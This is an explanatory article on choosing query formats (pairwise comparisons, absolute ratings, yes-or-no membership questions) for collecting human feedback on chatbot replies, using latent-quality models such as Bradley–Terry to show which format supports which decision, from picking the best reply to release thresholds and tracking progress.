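# Choosing query formats for eliciting human feedback on AI outputs

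## The three query formats and a model of how people answer them

Developers of chatbots and other generative AI systems depend on human judgement to assess qualities that no program measures well, such as helpfulness, honesty or tact. They show people some of a system's outputs, ask a question about them and record the answers. The best-known use of these answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of training methods that use people's judgements in place of a formula that nobody knows how to write. The people who answer are called raters, and each question about one or more outputs is called a query.

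Most queries take one of three forms. In a comparison query, the rater sees two or more outputs and says which is better or which has more of some quality. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. In a membership query, the rater says, yes or no, whether one output falls under a stated concept or rule.

### One judgement in three forms

Suppose a user pastes a plan to open a bicycle shop on borrowed money into a chatbot and asks for frank comments. The plan has a serious flaw, which is that its sales forecast assumes every month will be like July. Reply A points this out, explains what it means for the loan and suggests redoing the forecast with winter figures. Reply B makes the same criticism in two curt sentences. Reply C congratulates the user on a brave idea and doesn't mention the forecast. Reply D names the flaw and mocks the user for missing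 it. The developer wants to know how respectful these replies are.

As a comparison, the query might be "Which reply is more respectful, A or B?" The rating version might be "How respectful is reply B, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)?", and the membership version might be "Is reply B respectful, yes or no?" All three are about respectfulness, but the rater judges reply B against another reply in the first, a numbered scale in the second, and a personal sense of what "respectful" requires in the third.

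A thumbs-up button is best classed as an absolute rating on a two-point scale. Like a membership query, it yields one of two answers about a single output, but it names no concept. One user may give reply C a thumbs-up because it was pleasant to read, and another may give reply D one because it was right about July. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, a study of how to find the best items in a large pool, note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. A membership query gives all raters the same word, though two raters may still interpret it differently.

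The prompts in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrate the difference between a membership query and a comparison, though a language model answers them instead of a human rater. The harmlessness prompt lists considerations (whether the response is offensive, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, whether it gives careless advice on serious matters) and asks whether the response is harmful, yes or no. The prompt for Reddit data presents two answers and asks which one readers would be more likely to upvote.

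### What the answers are for, and which formats people use

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the classic way to train a chatbot on raters' answers. Developers first use the answers to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. Other methods need no reward model. Direct preference optimization adjusts the chatbot directly from pairs of a chosen and a rejected output, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization uses single outputs labeled only as good or bad. Developers can also use the answers only to evaluate systems, by counting how often raters prefer one system's outputs to another's.

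Three projects established the field's usual practices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time. They also gave 1-to-7 quality scores and yes-or-no labels such as "Gives harmful advice", so this project used all three formats. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

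Comparisons still dominate training. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as metadata. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that pairwise preferences have become so common that many people take RLHF to mean reinforcement learning from human preferences. They regard pairwise comparison as a very limited way for people to give feedback.

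The comparison often has more than two possible answers. A rater may use a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or an eight-point scale with no tie option. Researchers then discard most of that detail. Bai and colleagues, for instance, dropped the comparisons where the crowdworker had expressed the weakest available preference, and counted each of the rest as a win of equal weight.

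Ratings and yes-or-no labels are also used. Many chatbot products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. NVIDIA's HelpSteer data sets contain separate scores for attributes of a reply, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, object that analysts often convert such scores into wins and losses before fitting a model. In mathematics and similar fields, developers train outcome reward models on labels that mark each solution as correct or incorrect. Such a label has the same form as a membership answer, although it may come from an automatic checker rather than a person.

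Collecting comparisons for evaluation has become a business. The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous replies and lets them pick one or declare a tie. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8*, the slides of a course based on the textbook, that the company behind Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling comparison tests to other firms.

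The claim that nearly everyone trains on comparisons is hard to check for the large laboratories. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, so the claim rests largely on what practitioners know of one another's work.

### From a hidden quality to an answer

One unobserved number per output is enough, as a first approximation, to explain all three kinds of answer. Statisticians speak of a latent score or utility; "latent quality" will do here, with the symbol u. The idea is much older than AI. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) traces it to work by Thurstone in 1927 and Zermelo in 1929, which Bradley and Terry turned into a model for comparison data in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference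 between their latent qualities:

P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ(z) turns any number z into a probability. At z = 0 it gives 50%, so raters split evenly between two replies of equal quality. It rises towards 100% as z grows and falls towards 0% as z becomes more negative.

Suppose that for "respectful" the latent qualities are 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D. The gap between A and B is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so A beats B 73% of the time. B beats C equally often, because that gap is also 1. The gap between A and D is 3, so A beats D 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to all four qualities would not change these percentages, so comparisons alone cannot show whether any of the replies is good enough.

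A membership answer needs one more number. The rater has a threshold τ, the level of latent quality above which a reply counts as respectful, and the reply in effect competes with that threshold:

P(yes) = σ(u − τ).

With τ = 0.5, the four replies get a "yes" 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% of the time. Goldberger and Rudi also model a thumbs-up as an implicit comparison between an item and a threshold. They use a normal curve instead of the logistic curve used here, which makes little practical difference. They also let ratings and comparisons differ in how noisy they are, which matters more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), whom they cite, found that one latent scale fits human ratings and comparisons well as long as the model lets the two formats differ in signal quality. The example here gives every format the same noise to keep the arithmetic simple, but this is probably wrong for most real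 projects.

To model a rating on a longer scale, we treat the rater's impression of a reply as u plus random noise. A seven-point scale has six cutpoints, or borders between neighbouring scores, and the score depends on where the impression falls among them. If c is the cutpoint between 4 and 5, the chance of a score of 5 or more is σ(u − c), which is the membership formula with c in place of τ.

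Each rater has their own cutpoints. Suppose a lenient rater's cutpoints are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and a strict rater's are each one unit higher. The table shows what the model predicts in this case.

| Reply | Latent quality u | Chance that a rater prefers A to it | Chance of "yes" (τ = 0.5) | Average score, lenient rater | Average score, strict rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | – | 82% | 5.7 | 4.9 |
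| B | 1 | 73% | 62% | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| C | 0 | 88% | 38% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| D | −1 | 95% | 18% | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The strict rater's average for A equals the lenient rater's average for B. Someone who pooled the scores without accounting for who gave them could conclude that A and B are equally respectful, even though both raters perceive the same gap between them. Cutpoints don't affect how raters answer a comparison.

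The same approach extends to ties and graded preferences. Chen and colleagues describe Davidson's 1970 extension, which adds a parameter ν for how readily raters call a tie. With ν = 1, raters would call A and B equal 31% of the time, and A would still win 73% of the remaining comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) handles answers such as "A much better" and "A slightly better" by placing cutpoints on the difference in quality between two replies, whereas for ratings the cutpoints are on the quality of a single reply. Four cutpoints give the five-point scale described above, and the training procedure learns their positions from the data.

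### Working backwards from the answers

Developers can't observe latent quality, u, directly, so they estimate it by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. For a single pair, if A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap in u is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Bai and colleagues used the same relation to place whole models on the Elo scale used in chess, where one unit of u corresponds to about 174 points.

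A reward model extends the procedure to outputs that no rater has seen. Each training example consists of a prompt, the reply the rater chose and the reply the rater rejected. The model gives each reply a score, r, and the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model scores A one unit above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The larger penalty makes the procedure shift the scores further. For yes-or-no labels, the penalty has the same form but applies to a single output instead of a pair.

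Some evidence suggests that the curve has roughly the right shape. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in score, then checked how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the share followed the logistic curve closely. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, the scores were slightly under-confident. This supports the curve as a summary of many people's choices over many prompts, but we can infer little from it about any single rater, and the training penalty itself pushes the scores towards the curve.

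The plain model is too optimistic when one reply is vastly better than the other. It predicts almost no mistakes, but real people misread and press the wrong button however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under that assumption, A beats D 91% of the time instead of 95%, and even the widest gap can't raise the figure above 95%.

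### What the model takes for granted

The largest assumption is that a single scale exists. Respect towards someone who has asked for frank comments plausibly includes both courtesy and candour, and reply C is very courteous but hardly candid. A rater who cares mostly about courtesy could put C above B, while one who cares about candour could put it near D. The model would still give C a single score somewhere in between, which would match neither rater's view. Goldberger and Rudi likewise use common parameters for all evaluators and treat differences between people as noise. They call this a standard simplification and test it on synthetic data in which evaluators differ in accuracy and bias.

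Raters must also be stable, meaning that their thresholds and cutpoints don't change while they work. If a morning spent on replies like D lowers a rater's threshold for "respectful" from 0.5 to 0, B's chance of a "yes" rises from 62% to 73% even though B hasn't changed. Lambert disputes both assumptions in his lecture slides. He says that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the choice is complex, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one. He mostly asserts these claims rather than demonstrating them, and in his textbook he calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. These views are compatible, because a model that predicts most choices may still misdescribe the people who make them.

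Circular choices are weaker evidence against a single scale than they seem. Suppose raters answer three separate queries: A against B, B against C, and A against C. With the latent qualities above, random error alone will produce a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse) about 13% of the time.

That figure depends on the last assumption, that the error in one answer is independent of the error in the next. This assumption often fails, sometimes because of how developers collect comparisons. A rater who ranks four replies produces six pairwise results at once, and ranking nine replies produces 36. Those results can never form a circle, and a single misreading of reply B affects every pair that contains B. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one data set as though they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning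 it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training element.

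## Deciding what the answers must establish

A developer may collect judgements of respectfulness for several purposes. The simplest is to pick the best of the four replies to the bicycle-shop owner. The developer may instead need to decide whether reply B is acceptable to send at all, or to find out whether the chatbot has become more respectful since last year. Often the developer must choose between two versions of the chatbot, each better on some prompts, by weighing gains on some prompts against losses on others. These decisions depend on different facts about latent quality, and a format that establishes one of them may not establish another, however many answers the developer collects.

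*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether a type of data suffices for a decision. The paper studies reward functions, which assign a number to each step an AI agent takes, but the same reasoning applies to latent qualities. Some changes to the hidden numbers would leave the data unchanged, and the paper calls these the invariances of the data. The data suffice if none of these changes would alter the decision. The test assumes unlimited data, so a format that fails it will be insufficient at any sample size, but passing doesn't guarantee that the developer can collect enough answers.

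Comparisons, ratings and yes-or-no questions can all identify the best of the four replies, so the choice among them depends on noise and cost. Comparisons cannot detect a constant added to all four latent qualities, but such a constant doesn't change which reply is best. Ratings and yes-or-no answers also reveal the order if the same raters judge all the replies, because a given rater tends to give a better reply higher scores and more "yes" answers.

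### Whether a reply is good enough

Release decisions are different, because adding the same constant can move a reply across the threshold. Adding 2 to every latent quality while leaving the threshold at 0.5 raises the "yes" rates from 82%, 62%, 38% and 18% to 97%, 92%, 82% and 62%. Most raters say reply D is not respectful before the shift, and most say it is afterward. Every comparison probability stays the same, so a developer who has only comparisons cannot tell the two cases apart.

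Statistical software tends to hide the problem. Wu (2022) explains in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that analysts usually constrain the scores because the data don't determine the constant. They may require the scores to sum to zero, for instance. A positive score then means only that a reply is better than the average of its batch, and the whole batch may be very bad.

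According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a constraint of this kind settles the scores only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. Chatbot data rarely meet that condition. Raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt, so the replies to the bicycle plan and the replies to a request for a poem form separate groups, each with its own unknown constant. A reward model will still produce scores for both, say 1.8 for the loan advice and 0.9 for the poem, but no rater's answer directly measures the difference between them. A reward model's scores can be meaningfully compared only where similar training comparisons connect the items or their features, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). A developer who releases every reply that scores above 1, whatever the prompt, is therefore relying on how the reward model happened to generalise.

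The answers to a membership query determine u − τ, the difference between a reply's quality and the rater's threshold. Adding 2 to both u and τ would leave the answers unchanged, but this doesn't affect a release decision, which depends only on which side of the threshold each reply falls. The query must also use the developer's standard for release. A "yes" to "Is this reply respectful?" supports release only if respectfulness is what the developer requires.

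A small change to the comparison query can achieve the same thing. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the rater reject every reply on offer, and they treat rejection as one more competitor whose quality equals the threshold. If R is a reply's latent quality minus the threshold, the chance that the rater picks reply i is

P(i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j)),

where the sum runs over the replies shown and the 1 stands for "neither". With a threshold of 0.5, raters who see A and B choose A 63% of the time, B 23% and neither 14%. Raters who see C and D choose C 33% of the time, D 12% and neither 55%. An ordinary comparison would give the same result for both pairs, a 73% win for the better reply. Rho and Lee let the threshold vary with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer.

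The option is useful only if the developer keeps the "neither" answers in their natural proportion. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference data set has a label for "Neither response is valid", which its developers used only to remove examples. Discarding some of the rejections to balance the data would also do harm, by raising every reply's score by the same amount. Dropping half of them would raise the scores by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Reply C's score would go from −0.5 to about 0.2, and the reply would pass.

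Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier plus random noise in place of human raters. They drew up to 32 candidate texts for each of 1,000 prompts and returned the one with the highest score. Average quality improved with more candidates, but the number of bad texts that the reward model passed as acceptable rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, because each extra candidate is another chance for a bad text to receive an inflated score. When Rho and Lee raised the pass mark from 0 to about 0.6 after 16 candidates and 0.75 after 32, that number fell to 63, with little loss in average quality. The simulated raters were built to follow the formula above, so the experiment supports the arithmetic but is little evidence of how people would use a "neither" button.

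### What a score adds, and whose scale it is on

If a single rater's cutpoints (the thresholds between adjacent scores) stay fixed, a rating supplies much of what comparisons lack, which is information about whether a reply is good enough. On a 7-point scale for respectfulness, a score places the reply relative to six cutpoints at once, and a 6 suggests that the reply passes. Scores also give some information about the size of differences, since a 7 and a 3 suggest a wider gap than a 7 and a 6.

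Pooling scores from different raters undoes much of this, because a poor batch with lenient raters can receive the same scores as a good batch with strict ones. Psychometricians deal with this by giving each rater a strictness parameter. The model in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which covers ratings of summaries by people and by language models, is a typical example:

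log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = quality − rater's strictness − difficulty of the dimension − height of the step from c to c + 1.

Such a model can separate strictness from quality only if the raters have judged some of the same outputs or are linked through a chain of other raters who have. Without such a link between two groups of raters, the constant offset between them is unknown, as it is between two unconnected prompts.

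Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how shared items help in comparing raters. In their data, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. Seventy of the comments had more than 200 sets of ratings each and anchored the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol held the human-derived scores of these seventy fixed and asked nine language models to rate the same comments, which let them place each model's overall strictness on the human scale. All nine models reported hateful features more readily than the median person. When Sachdeva and Boudol instead let the models' ratings define a separate scale, they could not compare positions on the two scales directly. They had to shift the human scale until one question had the same position on both, and could then compare only distances.

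Even the order of the questions can change the scores. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models rated significantly more strictly, and for one of them the odds of going up a step on the scale fell by nearly half. They didn't test this on people, but a developer who wants to compare scores across batches would still be wise to keep the questionnaire fixed.

A rating scale also has no built-in pass mark. If a developer releases every output that averages 5 or more, the developer has chosen that threshold, and no rater has said that a 5 is good enough.

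### Whether quality has changed

Machine translation researchers had trouble tracking progress well before chatbot developers did. In the annual WMT competition, judges ranked five systems' translations of the same sentence. The rankings identified each year's best system but couldn't show whether the 2012 winner was better than 2007's. For *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rate single translations on a 100-point scale, for fluency and for how well they conveyed the meaning of a reference translation.

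The test sentences differed between the two years, and the later ones might have been harder or easier. To correct for this, Graham and colleagues ran one current system on both sets. Suppose the 2007 winner averages 50 and the 2012 winner 55, each on its own year's sentences. Suppose also that the current system averages 60 on the 2007 sentences and 54 on the 2012 ones. The later sentences are then 6 points harder, so the real gain is 11 points rather than 5. Across seven language pairs, Graham and colleagues estimated an average gain of 10 points.

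Their design also protects against changes in the raters, because the same workers rated translations from both years in the same batches. When a developer compares this year's average score with last year's and the raters were different people, the difference may come from the raters.

The need for linked comparisons suggests that the earlier failure arose because the competition never compared systems from different years. This is a narrower diagnosis than that of Graham and colleagues, who blame relative judgements in general. A developer can store last year's replies to a fixed set of prompts and ask raters to compare them with this year's replies to the same prompts. If the new replies win 73% of the time, quality has risen by about one unit, assuming a similar gain on every prompt. The raters' cutpoints don't affect this estimate. The comparison measures only the change in quality,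 so the developer still needs membership queries to report what share of this year's replies is acceptable.

### Gains on one prompt against losses on another

Choosing between two chatbots is harder than choosing between two replies, because each chatbot usually gives the better reply on some prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that no number of simple comparisons can settle such a choice. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has the better wording on two others. Model B wins two of the three prompts, but model A is far better overall if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2.

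Some data sets record only which of two replies to a prompt is better. One theorem shows that no algorithm that relies on such data can find the developer's most preferred model for every possible set of available models and every possible preference.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better reply to the second. Two developers agree on which reply is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their comparison data are identical, so an algorithm must return the same model to both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

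The theorem shows that comparisons alone can't guarantee the right model, but it doesn't imply that they usually lead to the wrong one. Because the preference in question is the developer's own, the developer can supply much of the missing information by deciding in advance that a medical error counts 500 times as much as clumsy wording. Someone has to supply it, because training does improve results on some examples at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

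Here the developer needs to know the size of each gap in a unit that means the same thing on every prompt. The unknown constant attached to each prompt makes release decisions impossible, but it is harmless here because it cancels when we subtract one reply's quality from another's. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a developer's preferences over whole models determine the underlying scores only up to a common scale and a separate constant for each prompt. So even if we knew exactly how strongly the developer prefers each reply to its rival, we still couldn't tell whether either reply is acceptable.

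### Whether choice frequencies already measure strength

One objection to the theorem is that it treats each comparison as having one fixed answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answers vary, and their frequencies reveal the size of each gap. The two developers in the proof would then give answers with different frequencies, so an algorithm could tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this claim. They show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones, because the error rate indicates the size of the gap. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

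Whitfill and Slocum respond that real data sets usually contain one comparison per pair, so nobody observes how often people choose one reply over the other. This objection has limited force because a reward model pools information from similar pairs, and Bai and colleagues found that score differences can predict choice frequencies well. But pooling creates another problem when raters disagree. Suppose 75% of people prefer reply X to reply Y by a gap of 1, and the other 25% prefer Y by a gap of 10. X wins 55% of the comparisons, although the average gap favours Y by 1.75. A person can't choose Y more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it, so the comparisons barely reflect the intensity of the minority's preference.

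According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), many repeated answers based on one set of utilities would recover those utilities, up to a constant. But if people differ and each answers a single comparison, every method falls short of the best achievable average utility in some cases. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and a person picks the better option 99.3% of the time when the gap is widest, users may get only about 40% of that achievable average in the worst case. Typical losses may be much smaller.

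Whitfill and Slocum's more persuasive argument is that how often raters prefer a reply shows how reliably they can see which reply is better, and this can differ greatly from how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with it, and accurate health information to dangerous misinformation, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two choices similar score gaps. Collecting more data wouldn't change this. Even where importance and frequency do rise together, the win rate changes so little near 100% that large gaps are hard to tell apart. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a gap of 5 gives a 94% win rate and a gap of 10 gives 95%.

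### Asking how strong a preference is

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters directly how strong their preference is. The rater chooses the better of two replies, then states their willingness to pay, which is the most they would spend to get that reply instead of the other. Economists use such questions to value goods that have no market price. Money has the advantage that five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, while a 5 on a rating scale doesn't necessarily mean five times as much as a 1.

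They collected over 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set. One rater put a price of 6.34 on getting a full answer about data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?", and 0.13 on getting a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" instead of a chatty one. The raters reported that stating a price added roughly 6–10% to the time per item.

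The data have clear weaknesses. Five people gave all the answers, and only one of them judged each item in the training data. On a small separate set, they agreed about 67% of the time. No money changed hands, which Whitfill and Slocum defend by citing research that found stated and real payments broadly similar. They also divided each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This assumes that raters care about their items equally on average, so it would inflate the prices of a person who happened to get trivial items. Rater-specific scales are therefore a problem here too, but the scales differ in the size of the unit rather than the position of the thresholds.

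To train on the prices, Whitfill and Slocum altered DPO to penalise the squared difference between the stated price and the gap that the chatbot implicitly assigns to the two replies. On new items, the altered method predicted prices with 56% less error than ordinary DPO, so the prices contain a learnable signal that the choices alone did not supply. Whitfill and Slocum also treat the fact that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak. Under that model, the noise on a given pair is logistic, but the gaps can vary from pair to pair in any way.

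The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. Raters gave a choice and a price for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, the method that used prices favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO, which used only the choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the price method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%, so the whole advantage comes from a net 28 cases. Whitfill and Slocum also say that they piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results, which makes an overestimate more likely.

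Full-scale training gave a more modest result. Whitfill and Slocum trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the real data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's replies beat GPT-4's. The version trained on prices won 5.9% of the time and the version trained on choices won 3.8%. Both figures are low and reported without margins of error. On new pairs, the two versions scored the preferred reply higher about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by price, while ordinary DPO did better on matters of style. We would expect this pattern if prices redirect training towards important differences without making it more accurate overall.

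Whitfill and Slocum's raters always saw two replies and priced the difference, so these results don't support scoring replies one at a time. A 1-to-7 score for each reply would be a poor substitute, because seven steps can't represent one gap that is 500 times another, and because every rater places the steps differently.

Money isn't essential either. Graded answers such as "A much better" measure strength of preference coarsely, and choices between gambles can measure it more finely. If a rater would take a 1% chance of correcting the medical error over the certainty of correcting a spelling mistake, the medical correction is worth at least 100 times as much to them, assuming they weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of preferences without any assumption about random error. Whitfill and Slocum suggest using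 gambles in future work but don't test them.

### From the decision to the format

The table gives the least demanding format that fixes the necessary quantity, assuming that a single scale of quality is a fair description.

| Decision | What the answers must fix | Suitable format | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best reply to a prompt | The order of the replies | Comparison query; ratings or membership queries also work if the same raters judge every reply | The best reply may still be unacceptable |
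| Decide whether a reply may be released | The reply's position relative to a threshold | Membership query, or a comparison with a "neither is acceptable" option | The question must state the actual standard for release |
| Track quality over time | The change in quality on a scale that has not moved | Comparisons of new replies with stored old ones on the same prompts, or ratings of both by the same raters | Comparisons show the change but not the level; new prompts need a correction for difficulty |
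| Trade gains on one prompt against losses on another | The size of each gap, in a unit common to all prompts | A question about the strength of preference between two replies, such as willingness to pay | Raters' units may differ, and the answers don't show whether either reply is acceptable |

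## Testing comparisons and ratings for noise, cost and conflict

Comparisons and ratings can both identify the best of the four replies to the bicycle-shop owner. When a decision allows either format, the developer should choose the one that gives the more accurate result for the same money. Which format does so varies with the task and the raters, so a small pilot in which the same people answer both kinds of question about the same outputs is a better guide than general rules.

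### Running a pilot

Suppose the developer takes 60 prompts with two replies each and recruits ten raters. Every rater compares the 60 pairs and also scores the 120 replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Half the raters start with the comparisons and half with the ratings, because people know the replies better the second time. The two sessions are a few days apart so that raters' memory of the first can fade. The software shuffles the prompts, randomizes which reply appears on the left and records how long each answer takes.

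The pilot should measure how consistent each rater is, how often raters agree with one another, how many seconds each answer takes and how often the two formats conflict. To measure consistency, the developer repeats some questions later in the same session and counts how often the rater gives the same answer. This rate depends on the outputs as well as the rater. Under the model described earlier, a rater who prefers B to C 73% of the time will repeat their answer only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). For A and D, which are much further apart, the figure is 91%. The developer can therefore compare two formats on consistency only by testing them on the same pairs.

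The same person must also answer both times. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a consistency test in which some people saw a pair of answers in one order and others saw it in the reverse order, so that nobody could rely on memory. The test found high rates of inconsistency, especially on hard questions. Some of that must be ordinary disagreement between people, so the test doesn't measure how consistent each person was.

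The median time per question is safer than the mean, because raters sometimes leave a question open while they do something else. The measured time should include reading as well as answering, because a comparison requires the rater to read two replies.

To test for conflict, the developer checks how often a rater chooses one of two replies but scores the other higher. The best-known study of the question shows that this rate takes some care to interpret.

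### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons can be more informative than scores if people make larger errors when they score than when they compare. This is true even though you can work out from two replies' scores which one scored higher, but can't recover the scores from a choice between them.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers and assigned each worker at random to one format. In one task, some workers estimated people's ages from photographs, and others said which of two people was older. Shah and colleagues then converted the scores into choices by comparing consecutive answers, so they could count errors the same way for both formats. The table shows the figures from the revised version of the study, *Estimation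 from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015).

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
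| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the "errors" are the share of answers on which workers disagreed with one another.

Comparing did better in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes, which test perception. Scoring did very slightly better for taglines, which are probably the closest to chatbot replies. The revision also weakened the original case for comparing. The largest gap in the 2014 version was for distances, where workers who scored were wrong 46% of the time and those who compared were wrong 17% of the time, but in the revised table that gap is only three points.

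Workers finished the comparison version of the task faster every time. But we can't calculate the seconds per answer, because the times cover whole tasks and the two versions of a task may contain different numbers of answers.

Shah and colleagues also worked out what the choice of format should depend on. Suppose a developer spreads n answers evenly over d outputs. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a score, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. The average squared error in an output's estimated quality is then

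scores: σ_c² × d/n

comparisons: k × σ² × d/n

where k depends on how widely the outputs differ in quality relative to σ. The term d/n is the same in both lines. So if comparisons are better for 50 outputs and 1,000 answers, they are also better for 500 outputs and 100,000 answers, provided both samples are large enough for the theory to apply. What matters is the noise in each answer and the spread of the outputs, and neither format is better as such.

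The theory doesn't show where comparisons start to beat ratings, because Shah and colleagues could only prove that k lies between two very distant bounds. With qualities between −1 and 1 and σ equal to 1, the 2014 bounds only guarantee that comparisons win when σ_c is above about 100, though in practice comparisons surely win at much lower values.

A calculation for a single pair gives a better idea of the threshold. If two replies are nearly equal in quality, a choice between them carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the difference between their scores, assuming the choice and the difference are equally noisy. The rest is lost because a choice doesn't record the size of the difference. Comparisons are therefore as informative as ratings when their noise is about 20% lower than the noise in the score difference. The noise must be lower still when the replies are far apart, because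 the rater then gives the same answer nearly every time. However, the calculation favors ratings because it assumes that raters can give any number and all use the scale in the same way.

Shah and colleagues' data are consistent with this. For three tasks, they estimated the true values from the answers of five workers per format. Comparisons gave clearly smaller errors than scores for distances and somewhat smaller errors for piano notes. For spelling, where the two formats were almost equally noisy, the errors were about the same (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

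They advise trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known and measuring the noise directly. A developer who wants to know how respectful a reply is has no true values, but can construct some pairs with an obvious answer, such as reply A and a copy of it with an insult added. The developer can use these pairs to catch careless raters and confusing forms, but they won't reveal much about noise on the close calls that make up most of the work.

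### What agreement can and cannot show

Without true values, developers usually fall back on agreement between raters. The raw percentages are easy to misread, because two people who answer at random will agree 50% of the time when they choose between two replies and only 14% of the time on a seven-point scale. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

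If raters agree on 65% of two-way choices and 45% of seven-point scores, and use all the options equally often, kappa is 0.30 for the choices and 0.36 for the scores. Agreement is therefore better on the scores after correcting for chance, despite the lower percentage. Plain kappa also understates how well the scores agree, because it treats a 6 and a 7 as no closer than a 1 and a 7.

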